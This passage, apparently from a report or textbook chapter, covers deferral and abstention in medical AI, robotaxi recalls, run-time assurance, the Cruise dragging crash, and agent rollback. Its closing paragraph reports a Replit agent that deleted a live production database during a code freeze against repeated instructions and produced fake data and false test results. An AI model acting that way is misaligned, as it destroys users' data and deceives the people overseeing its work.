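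SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mostly test whether a model knows the answers to answerable questions, whereas AbstentionBench also tests whether it detects flaws in a question. A hospital should test both, because a model may be asked whether a patient's left lung has collapsed when the radiologist's report doesn't mention that lung. Asking the model how confident it is can't replace these tests, because agents have improved more at estimating how often they succeed than at identifying which attempts failed.

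### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

If a robotaxi drives into a closed freeway lane, the software may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and responded badly. A better response alone could have prevented the mistake only in the second case. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has issued recalls for both kinds of failure. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls usually consist of a software update and a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

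Waymo's first recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The company therefore admits that its cars missed the signs in Phoenix, but leaves open whether the Bay Area cars failed to detect the construction, chose wrongly between hazards, or both.

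Waymo's remedy for both problems included new software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and allow more remote assistance. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 6 November, before the last three incidents, Waymo had tried to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo imposed further limits on 10 and 11 November.

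California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It said the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too, and on 19 November it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles.

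According to Tiền Phong's account of the filing, the cars in the first eight incidents did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo's public description is vaguer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, "unusual circumstances" may lead a car to enter a closed lane and keep driving in it.

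The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, police cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. Video of the attempt can't show whether the software missed the police lights or detected them and treated the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. The car needed to recognise that the lane was closed, but a monitor for unfamiliar images might well have raised no alert, because cones and police cars are common on the road.

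In two other Waymo recalls, the software detected enough to begin the right response but could fail to complete it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company states that a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus but drove on before its warning signals ended.

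The second recall of November 2026 falls in between. According to Tiền Phong, a car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at a junction in May, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the view ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. It had recognised the hazard but did not retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. An output check could cover this case with a rule that an order to stop stays in force until someone cancels it.

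The interim remedy for closed lanes was to take the cars off freeways. This rule limits the operating domain, so a car can follow it by checking its position on a map, without having to recognise cones. It is reliable but expensive. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, pointed out how much the business depends on reaching airports.

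Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But most of those miles involve no closed lanes, so the average hardly reflects the risk to a road worker in one. The absence of collisions in the eleven incidents also doesn't show that the cars detected the closures, since a closed lane can happen to be empty.

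To lift the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's own alarms can't provide all of this evidence, because the software raises no alarm for a closure it misses. The company could compare its driving records with the highway authorities' lists of closures, and have people review video to find unplanned ones. It could then report how often the software recognised a closure and how often the car responded correctly to the closures it recognised. The earlier limits on what a clean test run can prove also apply here. Three cars that pass the same cones on the same night should count as closer to one encounter than three.

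## Deciding when to refer a case to a person

The threshold for referring a case to a person should depend on the harm from mistakes and the burden of referrals. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out where to set it if both are known, along with the probabilities.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is to refer a case when even the model's best answer has a higher expected cost than a referral. Suppose that in the invented hospital a missed urgent scan costs 50, a false "urgent" costs 5, a referral costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. The unit doesn't matter, because only the ratios affect the decision. If p is the probability that a scan is urgent:

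- The answer "routine" costs 50p on average, which is less than 1 if p is below 2 per cent.
- The answer "urgent" costs 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 if p is above 80 per cent.
- Between these limits, a referral is cheapest.

For a scan with p = 10 per cent, "routine" would cost 5 on average, "urgent" 4.5 and a referral 1. If the model couldn't refer scans, it should switch from "routine" to "urgent" at a p of about 9 per cent, where either answer would cost about 4.5. If a referral cost more than about 4.5, the hospital should never refer a scan.

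In the simplest version of the rule, every error has a loss of 1, a referral has a loss of c, and the model answers only if one label has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond that limit. If c is 0.2, the model answers whether the probability is 88 or 96 per cent. The X-ray model's probabilities therefore have to be accurate mainly around 2 and 80 per cent.

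The cost of a referral can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). At night, when the only radiologist on duty also covers the emergency ward, a referral might cost 2 instead of 1. The limits would then move to 4 and 60 per cent, and the model would refer fewer scans.

Someone has to choose these costs, and few hospitals would want to assign one to a missed collapsed lung. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the costs are usually unknown in practice, and limits the share of referrals in each class instead. A hospital may find it easier to decide that its radiologists can take 20 referrals a day, but that limit also implies a relative cost. If it means that the model answers "routine" for scans with up to a 5 per cent probability of being urgent, the hospital is treating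 a missed urgent scan as only 20 times as bad as a referral. It should work out this figure and ask its doctors whether they agree.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are exact. Suppose the X-ray model is overconfident and reports the square of the true odds. At the lower limit, a reported probability of 2 per cent means odds of 1 to 49, so the true odds are 1 to 7, or one urgent scan for every seven routine ones. The true probability is therefore 12.5 per cent, and answering "routine" has an expected cost of 6.25, more than six times the cost of a referral. At the upper limit, a reported 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the true odds are 2 to 1 and the true probability is 67 per cent. To get the right decisions from this model, the hospital would have to set the limits at reported probabilities of 0.04 per cent and 94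 per cent.

This fault is easy to repair. The odds depend on the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by 2 gives the true odds. Developers often use labelled cases to find such a divisor, a method called temperature scaling. A single divisor can't repair a model that is overconfident about some kinds of scan and underconfident about others.

Checking probabilities near the lower limit takes many scans. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of 1,000 scans with a reported probability of about 2 per cent should be urgent, but chance alone could produce anything from 11 to 29. The hospital would need several thousand such scans to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from 3 per cent.

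The hospital can also skip the probabilities and search directly for the two score limits that give the lowest total cost on labelled scans. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates had large errors, and proposed several thresholds related to the classes. Limits chosen this way compensate for some of the error in the probabilities, but they suit only the population on which the hospital chose them. If 3 per cent of scans are urgent in the X-ray department and 12 per cent in the emergency ward, two identical-looking scans could have true probabilities of being urgent of 2 per cent in the department and about 8 per cent in the ward.

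### Error against coverage

A tester can measure what referrals achieve by sorting labelled scans by the model's confidence and referring the least confident ones first. The error-coverage curve plots the model's error rate on the remaining scans against coverage, the share of all scans that the model answers itself. The table shows an invented curve for 10,000 scans. The last column assumes that radiologists mislabel 2 per cent of the scans referred to them.

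| Coverage | The model's errors | Error rate of answered scans | Errors by model and radiologists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 4.0% | 400 |
| 90% | 198 | 2.2% | 218 |
| 80% | 104 | 1.3% | 144 |
| 60% | 42 | 0.7% | 122 |
| 40% | 24 | 0.6% | 144 |

The first 1,000 referrals remove 202 of the model's errors, while the last 2,000 remove only 18. The curve flattens because the model makes some errors with high confidence, and no reasonable threshold catches these. Lowering coverage from 60 to 40 per cent increases the total number of errors, because the model mislabels 0.9 per cent of the scans in that range and the radiologists would mislabel 2 per cent.

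The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the scans, so a model can have an excellent curve and badly calibrated probabilities. A hospital therefore needs only good discrimination to choose its threshold from the curve, but it also needs good calibration to use Chow's rule.

### A threshold with a guarantee

If the hospital picks the threshold that looks best on its 10,000 scans, the error rate may be low partly by luck. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv dealt with this problem in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method finds a threshold for which the true error rate of the answered cases is below a chosen target, with a chosen level of confidence. An invented example with 5,000 labelled scans, a target of 2 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent shows how it works:

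1. Set aside labelled scans that the developers did not use for training.
2. Try a threshold and count the answered scans and the errors among them, say 4,000 and 52.
3. Compute a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. The observed rate is 1.3 per cent, and for a single test the 95 per cent limit would be about 1.6 per cent.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a threshold that answers more scans. If it is above the target, try a stricter one. Halving the range each time, the search takes about 13 tries.
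5. Keep the threshold that answers the most scans with a limit below the target.

Each of the thirteen tries could produce a wrong guarantee by chance, so each gets only a thirteenth of the permitted 5 per cent risk. That raises the limit in step 3 from 1.6 to about 1.9 per cent, which is still below the target. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, while the model still answered almost 60 per cent of the images. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses.

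The guarantee covers all errors together. About 300 of the 10,000 scans are urgent, and at 80 per cent coverage the model makes 104 errors. The error rate would still be 1.3 per cent if all 104 were missed urgent patients. The hospital should therefore run the procedure separately on the scans labelled "routine", with a much lower target.

### Sets of answers and robots that ask

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. (The literature calls this share "coverage" too, but it has nothing to do with how many cases the model answers itself.) The simplest version works like this:

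1. Take 99 labelled cases that the developers did not use for training.
2. Note the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each case.
3. Rank these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least 0.15 into the set.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the probability the model gives to its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the top 90, in which case the correct answer is in the set. This doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model's sets still contain the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, but they are larger.

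A system can use the size of the set to decide whether to call a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, applies this to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model lists possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, and the procedure above uses its probabilities for the options to form the set. If "plastic bowl" gets 0.55 and "metal bowl" 0.35 (invented figures), both are in the set and the robot asks which one the person means. If only one option is in the set, the robot goes ahead.

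The guarantee covers the robot and the person together. If the person always picks the right option from the set, the robot does the right thing in at least 90 per cent of cases. It may do worse when it acts alone. Suppose that in 100 cases the set has one option 60 times, so the robot acts alone, and several options 40 times, so it asks. All ten permitted failures could be among the 60, and the robot would then be wrong in 17 per cent of the cases where it acts alone. A buyer who mainly fears unsupervised mistakes should ask for a guarantee on those cases, as Geifman and El-Yaniv provide.

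### When new cases differ from the old ones

Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new scanner, an epidemic or a change in which patients doctors send for X-rays can break this assumption, just when a hospital most needs the model to identify cases it can't handle reliably. The guarantees then no longer hold, and the procedure itself gives no warning.

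*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in the British health service. In 2023 the team ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services, without letting it affect any woman's care, using a threshold they had set on data from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system marked 11.3 per cent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers marked 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After the team reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, which at the second service was still about twice the readers' rate.

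The system ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new data, and only its threshold was wrong. Kelly and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their older data, where the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer.

The team noticed the problem quickly because it could measure the recall rate without knowing who had cancer. A shift in the opposite direction would have produced few recalls and many missed cancers, and the low recall rate might have been mistaken for an improvement. Checking for missed cancers takes far longer. The trial run of 9,266 women included only 73 cancers found at screening. Even if the system had marked all 73, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate would be about 4 per cent.

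Statisticians can correct for some known shifts. If portable scanners produced 5 per cent of the calibration scans but 15 per cent of the scans in use, the hospital can give each portable scan more weight in the calibration. It can't do this for a scanner with no scans in the calibration data, so that scanner's images should go to a radiologist until the hospital has enough labelled examples from it.

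### Whether the person would do better

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, which ignores how the person's accuracy varies from case to case. A scan that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the radiologist. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2018) proposed learning to defer, which compares the model and the person on each case. Suppose the model is 70 per cent likely to be right about one scan and the radiologist 60 per cent, while for another scan the figures are 90 and 99 per cent. With a fixed limit of 80 per cent, the hospital would refer only the first scan, but it would do better to refer only the second, because that is where the radiologist is more likely than the model to be right.

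To learn when to refer a case, a model needs training cases with both the correct label and the person's label. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag add "refer" to the model's possible answers. During training, the model gets credit for the correct label in every case, and also for "refer" whenever the person was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible division of work, in which the model refers a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer.

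Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial model, so Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a separate program whose only input is the finished model's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). From past cases with a known diagnosis, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score. It then refers a new case to a clinician if the clinicians did better at that score. It smooths these estimates because cancers are rare, and in one American dataset it had only 26 to learn from.

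The researchers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. At one setting, CoDoC's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 68.3 per cent, compared with 67.6 for the human readers. Its specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 96.9 per cent, compared with 96.1. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, though the rounded specificities imply about 20.

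On chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false positives for tuberculosis for three of five commercial models but could not improve the two best. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by letting it train on the test cases and refer up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely improved on the two models, so other referral rules based on these scores would not have helped much either. The radiologists were not clearly better than these two models at any level of confidence. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a referral system.

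All these figures depend on clinicians labelling the referred cases as they did in the past, when they also saw all the easy ones, and they may not do so. If a fifth of the invented hospital's 10,000 scans go to the radiologists and contain 200 of the 300 urgent ones, 10 per cent of the scans they see are urgent, instead of 3 per cent. They may then call more scans urgent because urgent cases have become common and because they know the model was unsure. Fatigue could also make them less accurate, or a shorter queue could give them time to look more carefully.

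CoDoC improved the results of every British reader whose decisions it had not learned from, raising sensitivity and specificity by an average of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the method works for different people, but these readers had also made their decisions on the ordinary mix of cases. Only a trial in which clinicians receive the cases CoDoC selects for them can show how they respond.

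### Trials in breast screening

The largest such test is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening with two readers or to screening with AI support. A commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

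Sánchez (2026) reports in a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that AI support in a screening trial raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. The detection rate could rise even if scans with only one reader contained cancers that a second reader might have noticed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening.

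*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support must not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI support met this requirement, though the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

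The trial is much stronger evidence than a study of old records, because the radiologists worked with the selected cases for well over a year. It supports a cautious form of referral, since at least one person still read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Sánchez adds that it measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

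The result also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the trial's version with a newer one on old mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, updating the software would therefore halve the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist. For interval cancers, the share with the top score stayed at about 45 per cent, so more than half of them would get a single reader under either version.

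A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 went further and let the AI system clear low-risk mammograms without any human reader. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls rose by almost as much, so false alarms increased roughly in proportion to the cancers found. If the system clears a mammogram from a woman who has cancer, nobody can catch the mistake until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening, so long follow-up is even more important here than in MASAI.

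Referral can also shift work from one group of staff to another. Kelly and colleagues used old mammograms from 115,973 women to simulate replacing the second reader with AI and sending disagreements to arbitration. Ordinary readings fell by 46 per cent, but arbitration readings rose by 60 per cent, from 7,740 to 12,408. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so a service short of senior readers might gain less than one would expect from the totals.

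### Groups that referral can harm

Selective answering can improve a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. Suppose again that the X-ray model treats portable scanners as a sign of urgency, so it does badly on patients who don't fit the pattern, such as urgent patients imaged on an ordinary scanner. Suppose also that the hospital refers every scan below a single confidence threshold.

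| Patients | Correct if the model answers all | Scans answered after referral | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 who fit the pattern | 855 (95%) | 720 | 713 (99%) |
| 100 who don't | 45 (45%) | 40 | 15 (38%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 760 | 728 (96%) |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent but lowers it from 45 to 38 per cent for the smaller group. The misleading sign causes the model to give wrong answers with high confidence for these patients, so the referrals remove a larger share of its correct answers than of its mistakes. The group still benefits in that 60 of its 100 patients are now referred to a radiologist. But these patients have to wait for a radiologist three times as often as the others, and most of the model's answers for the remaining 40 are wrong.

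In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues found this effect in real data. On several image and text datasets, including chest X-rays, more referrals widened the gap in accuracy between groups, and in some cases accuracy fell for the group already worst off. They also showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, the effect of referral on a group's accuracy depends on how accurate the system was for that group before any referral. If that accuracy was below 50 per cent, referring the least confident cases tends to lower it further.

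They reduced the differences before adding the threshold by training models to do well on the group with the highest error. Referral then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, so in the X-ray example they would first have to suspect the scanner.

A hospital can also set a separate threshold for each group so that the error rate among answered scans is the same for every group. For the smaller group in the table, that would mean referring almost everyone, because even the model's most confident answers for that group are often wrong. Other proposals require equal referral rates, so that nobody waits more often because of their group, but the model then has to answer more of the cases it gets wrong. When a model is much worse for one group, the hospital usually can't have both equal error rates and equal waiting.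 If errors do far more harm than delays, it should accept the unequal waiting until the developers have improved the model.

Learning to defer can help specific groups of patients without information about who belongs to them. In the British mammography data, the AI model was less specific than the human reader for women over 70, and CoDoC referred more of these women even without data on age. The referrals closed much of the gap, but the combination still did not outperform the reader for them. The method also depends on the people who receive the referrals. If radiologists tend to miss a disease in young women, sending them more young women's scans adds their errors to the model's.

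The hospital should therefore measure error and referral rates for each group at the threshold it uses. For small groups, these rates may remain uncertain. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but their data included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole study, about 20 had it. The estimated sensitivity for this group was 4.8 percentage points lower with the AI system than with the first human reader, and the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. Only data from many more screening services could show whether these women would be worse off with the AI system.

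## Choosing what the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if what the system does next is safer than carrying on. Designers can choose among four kinds of response, which differ in how much of its job the system keeps doing. The examples in the table are invented.

| Response | X-ray model | Self-driving car | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with tighter limits | Labels only scans from the makes of scanner it handles well | Drives at no more than 30 km/h | A main model that is still reliable within the new limits |
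| Switch to a simpler method | A fixed rule sorts patients by blood oxygen and pulse | A simple program keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead | Sensors and code that the fault has not affected |
| Move to a safe state | All scans go to the radiologists in order of arrival | The car leaves the traffic and parks | Time, a safe destination and enough perception to get there |
| Stop at once | The software shuts down and staff see an error message | The car brakes hard in its lane | A way of stopping that works without the main model, and a place where standing still is harmless |

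A fallback has to work after another part of the system has failed, so it should share as little as possible with that part. If a dirty camera triggers the alarm, a backup program that steers by the same camera is useless.

A second copy of the network doesn't help, because it has the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A car could pair its camera network with radar and a simple rule about distance.

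The same care applies to code and power. If the X-ray model runs inside the program that delivers images to the radiologists, a model crash can block every scan, including those that should now go to a person. On heavy lorries, springs press the parking brakes on and air pressure holds them off, so a loss of pressure stops the lorry.

### Letting an unverified controller act while recovery is still possible

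Switching to a simpler method is easiest to justify if engineers can prove that the simpler method is safe. The Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), combines such a method with one that performs better but cannot be verified. A decision module switches between the unverified controller, which may be a neural network, and a simple backup controller. Engineers certify the decision module and the backup in advance. The unverified controller acts as long as the decision module confirms that the backup could still recover, and the module switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

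Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use "run-time assurance" for the wider family of designs in which a checker can change or replace unsafe commands. The unverified controller that issues these commands can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

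The checker has to test whether recovery would still be possible after the next command, because by the time the system breaks a rule it may be too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

In an invented example, a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. The distance it needs has three parts:

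- During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
- While braking, it travels 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.
- The engineers add a margin of 5 metres, which makes 55.

The checker runs ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks:

1. At 58 metres from the lorry, the neural network commands a constant speed. The car would be 56 metres away at the next check, so the checker lets the command through.
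2. At 56 metres, the same command would bring the car to 54 metres, which is too close. The checker rejects it and the backup brakes.
3. The car travels another 50 metres and stops 6 metres from the lorry.

The checker works the same way whatever caused the network's mistake. Developers can also replace the network without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the checker and the backup.

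However, the proof depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the same checker would switch too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 47 km/h. A checker designed for a wet road would have to switch 95 metres from the lorry instead of 55, and the sensors would have to detect the lorry from that far away. If the sensors reached only 70 metres, the car would have to drive at just under 60 km/h. And if the checker's sensors missed the lorry, as Waymo's software missed some closed lanes, the checker would not brake.

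Other vehicles also move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) deals with this by calculating all the positions the car could reach within a short time. Control switches to the backup if this region overlaps with an obstacle or with the region another vehicle could reach.

Excessive caution can also restrict a system unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the unverified controller can operate only within the limits that have been proven safe. In their example, the car's brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared, but if the engineers can prove only 4, the car switches to its backup 10 metres earlier than necessary. Their design calculates the proven region for the current conditions and can choose among several backups.

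Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that a system can use an unverified backup if it checks its plans during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is enough because the system follows the last plan that passed the check if the backup fails to find a new safe one. The backup can therefore also be a neural network, but the check and its model of the vehicle still have to be correct.

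Designers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the car is safe again, the car may alternate rapidly between driving on and braking. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem.

Auto GCAS shows why a safety system should avoid needless interventions. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would lead many to do so. The designers therefore aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

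Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail.

### When stopping causes harm

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safe state may be circling at a safe height. Stopping a car can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated this problem at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers 7,632 cases of hard braking and reports that Cruise's cars contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which injured pedestrians, cyclists or other unprotected road users. These 7,632 cases include justified braking, so they don't give the crash rate for needless stops.

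The regulator also examined cases in which Cruise's cars stopped and stayed where they were. None led to a crash or an injury, but the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and how visible it was. A stationary car can also block an ambulance, and Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews.

For automated vehicles, engineers call the safe state a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates the condition's safety, because other options may be less risky.

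### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

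| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane, in view of the robotaxi's camera. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid any contact. |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h. The software registers a side impact. |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops with the woman underneath. |
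| +1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose between two fallbacks after a collision, staying put or pulling over, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a side impact, it was supposed to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the published investigation gives no reason for this rule except reaching a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

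The choice of fallback therefore relied on the same perception that had just failed. A side camera could see the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify them. The car stopped because of a simpler signal, wheel slip. Her body was blocking the car's movement, so a wheel spun, and the software responded by slowing to a stop without recognising that anyone was there. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected no fault.

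The woman survived. Both impacts had injured her before the car pulled over, but Koopman has no doubt that the pullover made her injuries much worse. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again by then. Waiting would have blocked a lane, which is a minor problem after a collision with a person.

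Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and changed the software so that in the same situation the car would stay put. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. One such event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Cruise's narrower range therefore depends on its simulations and review of past driving, and on whether these covered the right situations.

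### Undoing what a software agent has done

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave a refund paid and the booking still valid. The safe state for such a system is often an earlier one, which the company can restore only if it has prepared for this. The textbook chapter *Safety* lists undoable actions and the isolation of components among the classic ways to limit mistakes. For an agent, a company can use several measures together:

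- **Reversible actions.** A deleted file goes to a bin for 30 days, and an email waits ten minutes before it leaves.
- **Staged permissions.** The agent can at first only read data. It later changes a copy, then makes reversible changes to the live system. Irreversible actions always need a person's approval.
- **Backups and rollback.** The company stores copies of its data and can return to an earlier version. The agent has no access to the account that holds the copies.

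Following the logic of Simplex, a program outside the agent can check that a recent, working backup exists before a deletion goes through. Rollback still has limits. An online shop that takes 40 orders an hour and backs up its data every six hours can lose up to 240 orders, and it can't recall emails that customers have already received.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the database was in live production use. The agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and against repeated instructions. It also produced fake data and false test results.

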